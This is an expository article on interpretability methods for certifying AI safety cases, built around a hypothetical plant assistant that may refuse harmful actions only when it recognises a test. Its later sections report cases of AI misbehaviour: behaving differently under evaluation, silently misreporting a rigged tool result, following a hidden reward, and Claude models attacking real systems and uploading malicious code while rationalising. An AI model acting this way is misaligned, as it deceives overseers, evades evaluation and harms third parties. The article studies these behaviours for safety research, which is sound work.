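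Whether a divergence matters depends on the claim. If the later layers together cancel it, a claim about the output is safe, but a claim about one of those layers might not be. The harmful cases involve hidden pathways, which are inactive on natural inputs and influence the output only after an intervention. In one example, a unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$ and is zero for every natural state. Adding the average difference between classes A and B to the class B state $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ gives $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$. This switches the unit on, and the unit alone makes the network answer A.

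A hidden pathway can also have no visible effect until the context changes. Suppose a researcher patches the chemical plant assistant's state to remove its recognition of a test, and the assistant still declines to delete the alarm records. The patched state might cause it to delete them when the conversation also mentions a night shift, even though no natural state would. Researchers can't feasibly find every such context by testing, so Grant and colleagues recommend reporting the divergence and repeating interventions in varied contexts.

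### Ablation and large steering vectors

Mean ablation, which sets a component to its average value, can create an unnatural state just as setting the component to zero can, even though the average is taken over natural states. In the example with two classes, the natural states of class A are $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 1, 0)$, with scores of 0.25 and 0.5, and any positive score means A. Their average, $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$, scores 0. A network may therefore fail after mean ablation because it can't process the average, rather than because it needed the information the ablation removed.

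Steering vectors can take a network much further from its natural states. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) compared steering with patching an activation through all the remaining layers. Patching at only one layer achieved less than 2% of the effect of patching through all of them, and steering by an amount typical of natural changes was similarly weak. Vectors 77 times as long as the median natural change achieved 54% of the effect in a Qwen model, and vectors 26 times as long achieved 82% in a Llama model. The successful vectors did not recreate the state that the model normally uses at that layer.

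A comparison with random directions may not expose the problem. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) gave models a cue naming a wrong answer, then tested whether their later explanations depended on the cue. In one model, a direction that predicted the cue very well had a much larger effect than a random direction with matched geometry. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled cue labels reproduced 61% to 76% of that effect with edits of a similar size. Eftekharizadeh also found that directions of equal length can produce edits of different sizes, so researchers need to measure the size of each edit.

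### Keeping patched states natural

Grant and colleagues propose training DAS to avoid divergence. For each swap, they take natural activations from inputs where the algorithm's variables have the values the patched state should encode. They average those activations and penalise the rotation when the patched state is far from the average. On the Alpaca price task, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering IIA. In an artificial task, training on the penalty alone reduced the distance between patched and natural states from 0.032 to 0.007, and IIA stayed above 99%. Across 30 training runs, alignments with less divergence tended to work better on classes left out of training.

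The method needs natural examples of each combination of values, but these were rare in the price dataset, so the researchers had to generate more. The target is also an average, which can be an unnatural state, as with class A. Grant and colleagues say the penalty reduces the risk of hidden pathways but doesn't eliminate it.

Steering can follow the curve on which natural activations lie instead of a straight line. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found that this kept a model's predictions closer to the intended distribution. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes another approach, in which a generative model trained on activations is used to move steered states back towards natural ones. The paper also provides test cases with known harmful interventions, so that researchers can measure how well a detector finds them.

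### Reconstruction error as a check

A reconstruction method trained on natural activations should do worse on states unlike any it has seen, so a researcher can pass each patched state through an SAE and compare its reconstruction error with the errors for natural states. Grant and colleagues use a local version of this check, which rebuilds a patched state as a weighted sum of its nearest natural neighbours, with weights that add up to 1. Reconstruction error is more useful here than as a test of an explanation, because it only has to indicate whether the state resembles the training data.

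Even so, reconstruction error can be higher for a sound test than for a misleading one. The natural states of the three-unit network lie on the line through the origin and $(1, 1, 0)$. A reconstruction restricted to that line has a squared error of 2 on the sound test's state, $(-1, 1, 0)$, but only 1.5 on the misleading test's state, $(1, 0, -1)$. Leaving out $h_2$ fixes this, since the errors become 0 and 1. But if the researcher leaves out everything that doesn't affect the output, only $h_1 + 2h_3$ remains. It equals $-1$ after either swap, which is also its natural value for $x = -1$, so both swaps pass the check.

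Reconstruction error can also be low for extreme states. A dictionary with an entry along $(1, 0)$ for harmful requests can reconstruct $(50, 0)$ perfectly, even if natural strengths never exceed 1. The local version has a similar weakness, because its weights can be negative, which lets it extrapolate far beyond the neighbours. The researcher also has to check the strengths and combinations of entries. But the error can be large for a natural state that is rare in the training data, such as one containing the plant's maintenance code.

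Other measures of naturalness also need a suitable baseline. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that intervened activations in Gemma 3 had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals, and calls this well within the natural range. But the central 90% of natural pairs ranged from 0.997 to 1.000, so 0.99 would be unusually low. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library, flags activations more than 2 units from the natural average, after adjusting for how the coordinates vary together. Unless this distance is corrected for the number of dimensions, an ordinary activation with 768 coordinates would typically score about 28 and be flagged. The library also labels a flagged patch harmful if it has a substantial effect, so it would label the sound test of $h_1$ harmful.

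Even a completely natural patched state can be misleading. Swapping the parasite feature that linked gender to verb number could turn the state for "the woman" into one the model might normally have for "the women". Sutter and colleagues point out that such a state may be one "the model visits naturally, just not from these inputs". Its reconstruction error would be low, but the conclusion that gender controls the verb would still be false.

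## Certifying an explanation of safety-relevant behaviour

A regulator might ask the operators of the chemical plant for a safety case before they leave the assistant unsupervised. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If the operators argue that the assistant won't delete alarm records because it follows the harm rule, their case depends on that explanation of its refusals, which has to hold in conditions nobody has tested.

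### Four claims in a safety case

The operators' argument contains four claims that need different evidence:

- Influence: the variable that the explanation names affects the behaviour. Here, the harmfulness of a request affects whether the assistant declines it.
- Exhaustiveness: nothing that the explanation leaves out has an important effect.
- Coverage: the explanation also holds on rare and new inputs, such as an instruction that contains the maintenance code.
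- Durability: the explanation still holds after further training, and a good score still means something after someone has optimised for it.

Evidence that harm influences the behaviour can't decide between the two rules, because harm matters under both. They differ on whether harm is the only factor, since the harm rule implies that recognising a test makes no difference. The absence of an effect is harder to show than its presence, because a researcher who finds no effect may have looked in the wrong place.

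A certification can become unreliable in two ways. Further training changes the network, so an explanation of the old weights may not fit the new ones. Optimising for a criterion can also make a good score on it misleading, even if the network stays the same. For example, the autoencoder that Zhang and Turner started on false statements reached almost the same FVE as a normal one.

| Criterion | Influence | Exhaustiveness | Coverage | Durability |
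|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | No. The later layers play no part in the score. | No. The missing variance may include what decides the output. | No. Errors on rare inputs barely change an average. | No. Optimising it can preserve false descriptions. |
| Output preservation | Partly. Removing a part can show that the output depends on it. | Partly. Other parts may be unnecessary on the tested inputs, but backups can hide a second mechanism. | No. The score is an average over familiar text. | No. Training on the output can produce a new route to it. |
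| Matching responses to small changes | Yes, near the tested inputs. | Only within the layer compared. | No. Large changes may have different effects. | No. A transcoder can match the slopes without matching the mechanism. |
| Interchange intervention accuracy | Yes, if the map is restricted, the patched states are harmless and false algorithms score worse. | Partly. Failed swaps can reveal a missing variable if the inputs vary it. | Only for inputs like those sampled. | No. A search over maps can create the effect. |
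| Exact causal abstraction on a finite set | Yes, relative to the map. | Only for variables that differ within the set. | Yes inside the set, no outside it. | No. New weights need a new check. |
| Statistical certificate | Same as the score it certifies. | Same as the score it certifies. | It bounds the average failure rate on a stated distribution. | Only if someone repeats it on the new network with fresh samples. |
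| Formal proof about outputs | Not by itself. It can bound the output without identifying a cause. | Partly. It has to bound the effect of every part it ignores. | Yes, for every input in a stated set. | New weights need a new proof, but optimisation can't make a valid proof false. |

### Harmful or tested

Let $H$ be true if the assistant takes a request to be harmful, $T$ if it takes the situation to be a test, and $D$ if it declines. The two high-level models are

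$$\text{harm rule: } D = H, \qquad \text{test rule: } D = H \wedge T.$$

The two rules disagree only when $H$ is true and $T$ is false. The operators could try to create this case by sending a harmful request under realistic conditions, but if the assistant still recognised a test, both rules would predict a refusal.

The interchange intervention proposed earlier avoids this problem. It copies only the state aligned with $T$ from an ordinary conversation at the plant, which can be harmless, into a run where the assistant receives a harmful request and recognises it as a test. The assistant should then delete the records if it follows the test rule, but still decline if it follows the harm rule.

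Because the source is harmless, the copied state might also indicate that nothing harmful is happening. The assistant might then delete the records even if it followed the harm rule. The researcher can check for this by repeating the swap with a harmless request from a test as the source. $T$ is then true in both runs, so both rules predict a refusal.

| Source from ordinary use | Source from a harmless test | What the results support |
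|---|---|---|
| Declines | Declines | The harm rule, if the first swap really changed $T$ |
| Deletes | Declines | The test rule, if the map did not create the link |
| Deletes | Deletes | Neither rule. The copied state may carry harm too, or the swap may disrupt refusals in general |
| Declines | Deletes | Neither rule. The alignment is probably wrong |

If the assistant declines both times, the researcher still has to show that the swap reached the right state. The assistant may store the result of recognising a test at several positions, and any copies the swap missed could still cause the refusal. The researcher can check whether the swap changes something else that should depend on $T$, such as whether the assistant remarks that the exchange looks like a test. If it stops making such remarks but keeps declining, that supports the harm rule. If none of 200 independent swaps led to a deletion,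 the researcher could conclude with 95% confidence that the deletion rate is below about 1.5% for conversations like those sampled.

A deletion would be alarming, but it could still come from a parasite feature. The researcher can check by using the same kind of map to link refusals to something irrelevant, such as whether the conversation happened on a weekday. If copying "weekday" also makes the assistant delete the records, the original result is not evidence for the test rule. The researcher should also repeat the swap in varied contexts, in case the patched state activated a pathway that natural states never use.

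The assistant may also follow neither rule. It could always decline the most dangerous requests but decline lesser ones only during tests:

$$D = S \vee (H \wedge T),$$

where $S$ is true for severe harm. Swaps on requests to delete records would not then predict how it handles a request to open a pressure valve. If 30% of swaps led to deletions, the operators would need to find out which ones before treating the harm rule as a good approximation. Even a clear result for the harm rule would leave the maintenance code untested unless it appeared in one of the inputs.

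### Tracking evaluation awareness

Anthropic has tried to measure something like $T$ in Claude Opus 4.6. In one safety test, the model learned that an engineer who planned to shut it down was having an affair, and it did not blackmail him. Its written reasoning did not mention being tested, but the natural language autoencoder described the model as thinking that "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

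Nobody can observe the model's belief, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed three conditions that should raise or lower it. They took descriptions at 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if a grader flagged at least one description. The grader's labels matched the researchers' on 97% of 186 descriptions.

The first comparison was between evaluations and real use. The grader flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of these the model's written reasoning never mentioned a test. The 5% threshold is a weak cutoff, because 2 in 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. A transcript also counts as aware if any of its 50 descriptions is flagged, which magnifies the grader's mistakes. If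 the grader wrongly flagged 1 description in 100, and the mistakes were independent, 39% of ordinary transcripts would count as aware.

The researchers then steered the model by subtracting its activations on a neutral prompt from those on a matched prompt saying it was being tested, and adding the difference at every layer. On all six evaluations they sampled, steering towards testing increased measured awareness and steering away reduced it. Anthropic had also steered away from testing on nine alignment evaluations during the audit before Opus 4.6's release. Six showed almost no awareness before steering. On the other three, measured awareness and written remarks about testing both fell steadily as the steering got stronger.

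Finally, Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, a chemistry exam question became a message from someone who had just run a measurement in the lab. Measured awareness stayed the same or fell on all eleven, though some of the differences were within the noise.

The evidence that these descriptions reflect evaluation awareness comes from the manipulations, not from how well the autoencoder reconstructed activations. The steering experiment is probably the weakest of the three because it added the direction for testing at every layer, including the one the verbalizer reads. The verbalizer might therefore have mentioned tests even if the model made no use of that information. The comparisons with real use and realistic prompts avoid this problem, but the texts they compare also differ in wording. Together, the results support the claim that the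 descriptions track something related to being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the measure isn't calibrated, so a score of 20% does not mean that the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time.

It can also miss obvious cases. On the blackmail evaluation, the descriptions mentioned testing less often than the model's own responses did. The researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from responses several thousand tokens long, but even the descriptions of tokens next to a written remark about testing often didn't mention it.

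A safety case must also establish whether the model behaves worse when it no longer recognises a test. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that suppressing representations of being tested increased misbehaviour in some evaluations. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind describes this work as influential in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The intervention provides evidence that these representations influence behaviour, because suppressing them changes the behaviour itself. It does not isolate $T$ as cleanly as the swap for the plant's assistant would, because a steering vector may also affect other differences between the two prompts.

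### Editing a reward and tracing an answer

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used their autoencoder to change Opus 4.6's representation of a reward. The system prompt contained a line of code that gave a small reward for even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number between 0 and 100. The model always gave an odd number when that line was removed, but when it was included, the model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward.

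The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the autoencoder's description at the last character of the line of code. They reconstructed an activation from each version, averaged the differences over five descriptions, and added the result at that one token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector, and every answer was still a number. In the earlier experiment with the rabbit and the mouse, the edited description contained the word the model went on to write, so steering might have just promoted that word. This edit mentioned neither odd numbers nor any particular answer.

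The evidence again comes from an intervention, and it supports a claim of influence, but a random vector is an easy baseline to beat. The edited description might have made the model more cautious, or more likely to follow the user's request whatever the reward. A stricter test would reward odd numbers and ask for an even one. If the vector reversed the perceived reward, the model should give even numbers more often. Another test could change "reward" to an unrelated word and keep the resulting vector the same length.

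In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, although its instructions told it to report results accurately. The autoencoder's descriptions indicated that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the conflict but had not planned to deceive.

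They checked the account with an attribution graph, which estimated how SAE features contributed to the answer. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active throughout the original problem. When the model answered, it attended more strongly to this earlier result than to the tool's output. The graph is therefore the evidence for where 491 came from, but it did not test whether the model intended to deceive. The evidence on that point is still the autoencoder's wording.

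A study of Claude 3.5 Haiku in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a collection of preliminary results, largely reversed a behaviour. The model answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly, but accuracy fell to 48.1% when each question came with a statement that the user meant harm. The researchers found that features for harm and refusal reduced the model's attention to the correct option. Steering against a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%, a net recovery of 58 of the 67 lost answers. This is strong evidence that the feature influences the answers, but the nine remaining errors leave open whether the explanation is complete.

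### Attacks that the models described as simulated

In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity exercises. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation.

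In July, Anthropic had accepted this explanation and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It later wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims about the model's beliefs, because they relied only on what the model had said. The question, similar to the one about the plant's assistant, is whether Mythos 5 attacked because it believed its targets were simulated or would have attacked anyway.

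Anthropic's researchers went back to points in the transcript, edited the evidence and let the model continue. Just before the model committed to uploading the package, signs of a real network raised the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. Even if the model acted in every one of the 12% of runs where it didn't raise the possibility, it must have both raised it and acted in about a third of all runs. This refutes the rule that the model attacks only when it sees no chance that the target is real.

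When the researchers removed the uncertainty by adding a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier.

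The pattern was different for another, unreleased model, which had attacked outside systems and stopped after recognising the name of a real company. When the researchers replayed that moment, the model backed down within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs, and never if the company's name was fictitious. They also tried starting its reasoning with a sentence they had written. It backed down in every run if the sentence said the environment was real, in 14% if the sentence was neutral, and in none if it said the environment was simulated. The belief written into the reasoning clearly affected this model's behaviour, although an inserted sentence may work partly as an instruction.

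These experiments edit the model's input or its written reasoning, so they can't locate an internal variable. Anthropic looked for one with its autoencoders and the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. Words such as "probably" scored highly at 11.6% of positions in sentences that described the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2% in matched sentences. Mythos 5 called the environment simulated in 234 actions, and for 44 of these the autoencoder gave signs that it was real.

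Anthropic calls this weak evidence of unspoken doubt. One reason for caution is that separate copies of Mythos 5, shown each tool output in isolation, judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. The verbalizer starts as a copy of the model under study, so it might draw the same inference from an activation that only encodes a genuine-looking payment page. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that the verbalizer is less able to add its own inferences because it sees only one activation.

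Other descriptions portrayed the models as rationalising. One group came from answers in which the unreleased model said it would not attack real targets but carried on with the task. The autoencoder gave a stable signal of rationalisation in 10 of 210 such answers, and in none where the model acknowledged real targets and stopped. Only 15 answers to that question were not followed by further work on the task. At the same rate, 15 answers would produce fewer than one signal on average, so its absence is weak evidence. Anthropic also notes that "building a justification for continuing" may simply describe what the model was writing.

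Interventions on the transcript therefore produced the main result for Mythos 5, that doubts about the simulation did not deter it. Anthropic nevertheless says it trusts the resampling and interpretability results less than written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions, because researchers have more experience interpreting those.

Anthropic ran into the problem of recognised tests again when it tried newer models on a simulated version of the incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and its successors Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The successors did so only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated. Their lower rate may mean they are safer, but the experiment can't show what they would do on a real network.

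Another incident led to an open disagreement on this point. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that during tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Mythos 5 took actions outside its task in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. According to *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), from the technology site XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and AISI both found newer models less aggressive but disagreed about whether better training or awareness of the test explained the improvement. A swap of the state for $T$ could help settle this if researchers could find that state and show that the swap had changed it.

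### What a proof can cover

All of these experiments sample a small number of cases. A mathematical proof can cover every input in a set without running the network on each one, and an explanation of the network can make the proof shorter. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) developed this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studying one-layer transformers without MLPs that had learned to find the largest of several numbers.

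Suppose such a model receives four numbers, each with 64 possible values, which gives $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. One could prove the model's accuracy by running it on all of them, but this would require no understanding of the model and would become impossible for longer inputs. An explanation allows a shorter proof. If the attention head attends to the largest number and copies it to the output, one can check these two operations separately.

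Leave out the effects of position and of the direct path from the last token. Suppose the largest number always gets an attention score at least 5 higher than any smaller one. Three smaller numbers can then take only a little attention away from it, and its weight is at least

$$\frac{1}{1 + 3e^{-5}} \approx 0.98.$$

If full attention to the largest number gives the right answer a lead of at least 10, and full attention to a smaller number puts it behind by at most 20, the lead is always at least $0.98 \times 10 - 0.02 \times 20 = 9.4$. The model is then correct on all 16.8 million inputs, and the proof needs only two $64 \times 64$ tables, one for attention scores and one for outputs.

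If the proof is valid, a poor explanation makes the bound weaker but not false. If the score gap could be as small as 0.5, the guaranteed attention would fall to 0.35 and the calculation would no longer guarantee the right answer. The model might still be right, but the proof would have to leave those inputs out of its accuracy bound. No other criterion in the table has this property, since a false description can have a high FVE and a false algorithm can have a high IIA.

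Gross and colleagues constructed 102 computer-assisted proof strategies and applied them to models trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. The strategies also carried over between separately trained models. This helps with durability, because one can rerun a strategy after further training, when the old proof no longer applies.

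The main obstacle was the part of the weights that the explanation treated as noise. A proof has to allow for the worst case in this part, and the worst-case errors accumulate from one calculation to the next. The Lipschitz bounds for deep networks became useless for a similar reason.

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) proved guarantees about circuits using programs that verify properties of neural networks. These programs can prove, for example, that a circuit agrees with the full network on every image that differs from a given image by no more than a stated amount at each pixel. Another guarantee covers every value in a continuous range that could be patched into the removed parts, which avoids some of the instability that Miller and colleagues found when they changed the ablation. The experiments used small image classifiers.

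Formal proofs have therefore covered one-layer transformers and small vision models. Asiaee tested statistical certificates on GPT-2 small, and Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal applied theirs to Llama-3-8B, but these certificates bound averages over sampled text. To prove that the assistant never carries out a harmful request, the plant's operators would need more than a method that works at its scale. They would also need exact definitions of "harmful" and of the set of possible requests, and neither exists. They could state a narrower property exactly, such as that the assistant never issues the command that deletes alarm records.

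### Stating what would refute a claim

Where no proof is possible, researchers can at least decide beforehand what result would count against an explanation. Eftekharizadeh proposed such a standard in September 2026. In his experiments with cues, described earlier, each question came with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. Across 2,116 questions, adding this sentence made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, yet their explanations mentioned the expert at most 1.8% of the time. A model might leave the expert out because it makes no internal use of the cue when producing its explanation, or it might use the cue without naming it.

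The proposal pairs three kinds of evidence for internal use with results that would undermine them.

| Evidence | Result that would undermine it |
|---|---|
| A few components carry most of the effect | Equally important components, chosen without regard to the cue, recover as much |
| Patching activations from the answer into the explanation changes it | Activations from a run with a different cue, or with none, change it by the same amount |
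| A direction predicts the cue on new questions, and editing it changes the output | A direction fitted to scrambled cue labels has an equal effect |

The relevant quantity is the difference

$$\text{specificity} = \Delta(I_C) - \Delta(I_0),$$

where $\Delta(I_C)$ is the effect of an intervention on the cue and $\Delta(I_0)$ is the effect of a matched intervention without information about it. In the strongest case, where scrambled labels reproduced most of the effect, only 24% to 39% was specific to the cue.

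The standard also requires researchers to choose where to intervene before seeing which location works, and to use the final test data only once for each method. If they kept trying methods until one passed, the success would not be good evidence. The standard also forbids them to keep strengthening an intervention until the model's text changes.

None of the three kinds of evidence met the standard in the three main models. A fourth model passed on one measure, but the real and control interventions had changed its activations by different amounts. The experiment had also changed both which option the expert named and whether it matched the model's answer at the same time. Eftekharizadeh reports both problems alongside the pass. He takes a failure to show only that the claim is "not established", since the model could use the cue through an untested route.

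This asymmetry is a problem for the plant's operators, because the harm rule requires them to show that $T$ has no effect. They can still agree in advance to give up the harm rule if copying $T$ causes more deletions than copying a state fitted to scrambled test labels. That control would probably not detect a parasite feature. A parasite feature can separate tests from ordinary use, which a direction fitted to scrambled labels can't do, so the parasite would have the larger effect. The researcher would also need the comparison with weekdays.

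### Whether certification is the right aim

The argument for certification is strongest when a failure would be rare and serious. Ordinary testing may never include the maintenance code, and a model that recognises tests may behave well in all of them. More tests of the same kind would not solve either problem, but a proof about every input could. Even an unsuccessful attempt at a proof would identify the parts of the network that the explanation does not cover.

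Two leading interpretability teams no longer make a full account of networks' mechanisms their main goal. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress empirically. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic, whose team now favours work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models and investigating incidents.

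One reason for the change is that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors that read activations may have to supply the missing information before anyone can certify an explanation. Anthropic already runs monitors based on activation-reading tools, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

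Uncertified explanations have already helped investigators. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and the autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model represented the users as Russian speakers. This led the researchers to training examples with prompts translated into English but replies left in the original language. In a separate test, AI agents had to work out why a model behaved oddly. Its developers had trained it to exploit known flaws in the systems that grade models. Agents with the autoencoder could find the cause without access to the training data, while SAEs did not reliably help. But the descriptions from an autoencoder trained on a later layer never mentioned those grading systems.

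Missed cases undermine a safety case that treats the absence of alerts as evidence of safety, whereas false leads only take up an investigator's time. Anthropic found that some of its new monitors, which read models' reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Its live monitors reliably caught the same behaviour.

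A safety case can also reduce its reliance on any explanation. Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the exercises had been properly cut off from the internet. The plant's operators could similarly keep the alarm records on a system the assistant can't write to. They then wouldn't need to know which rule the assistant follows to protect the records. The explanation would still matter for everything else the assistant has permission to do.
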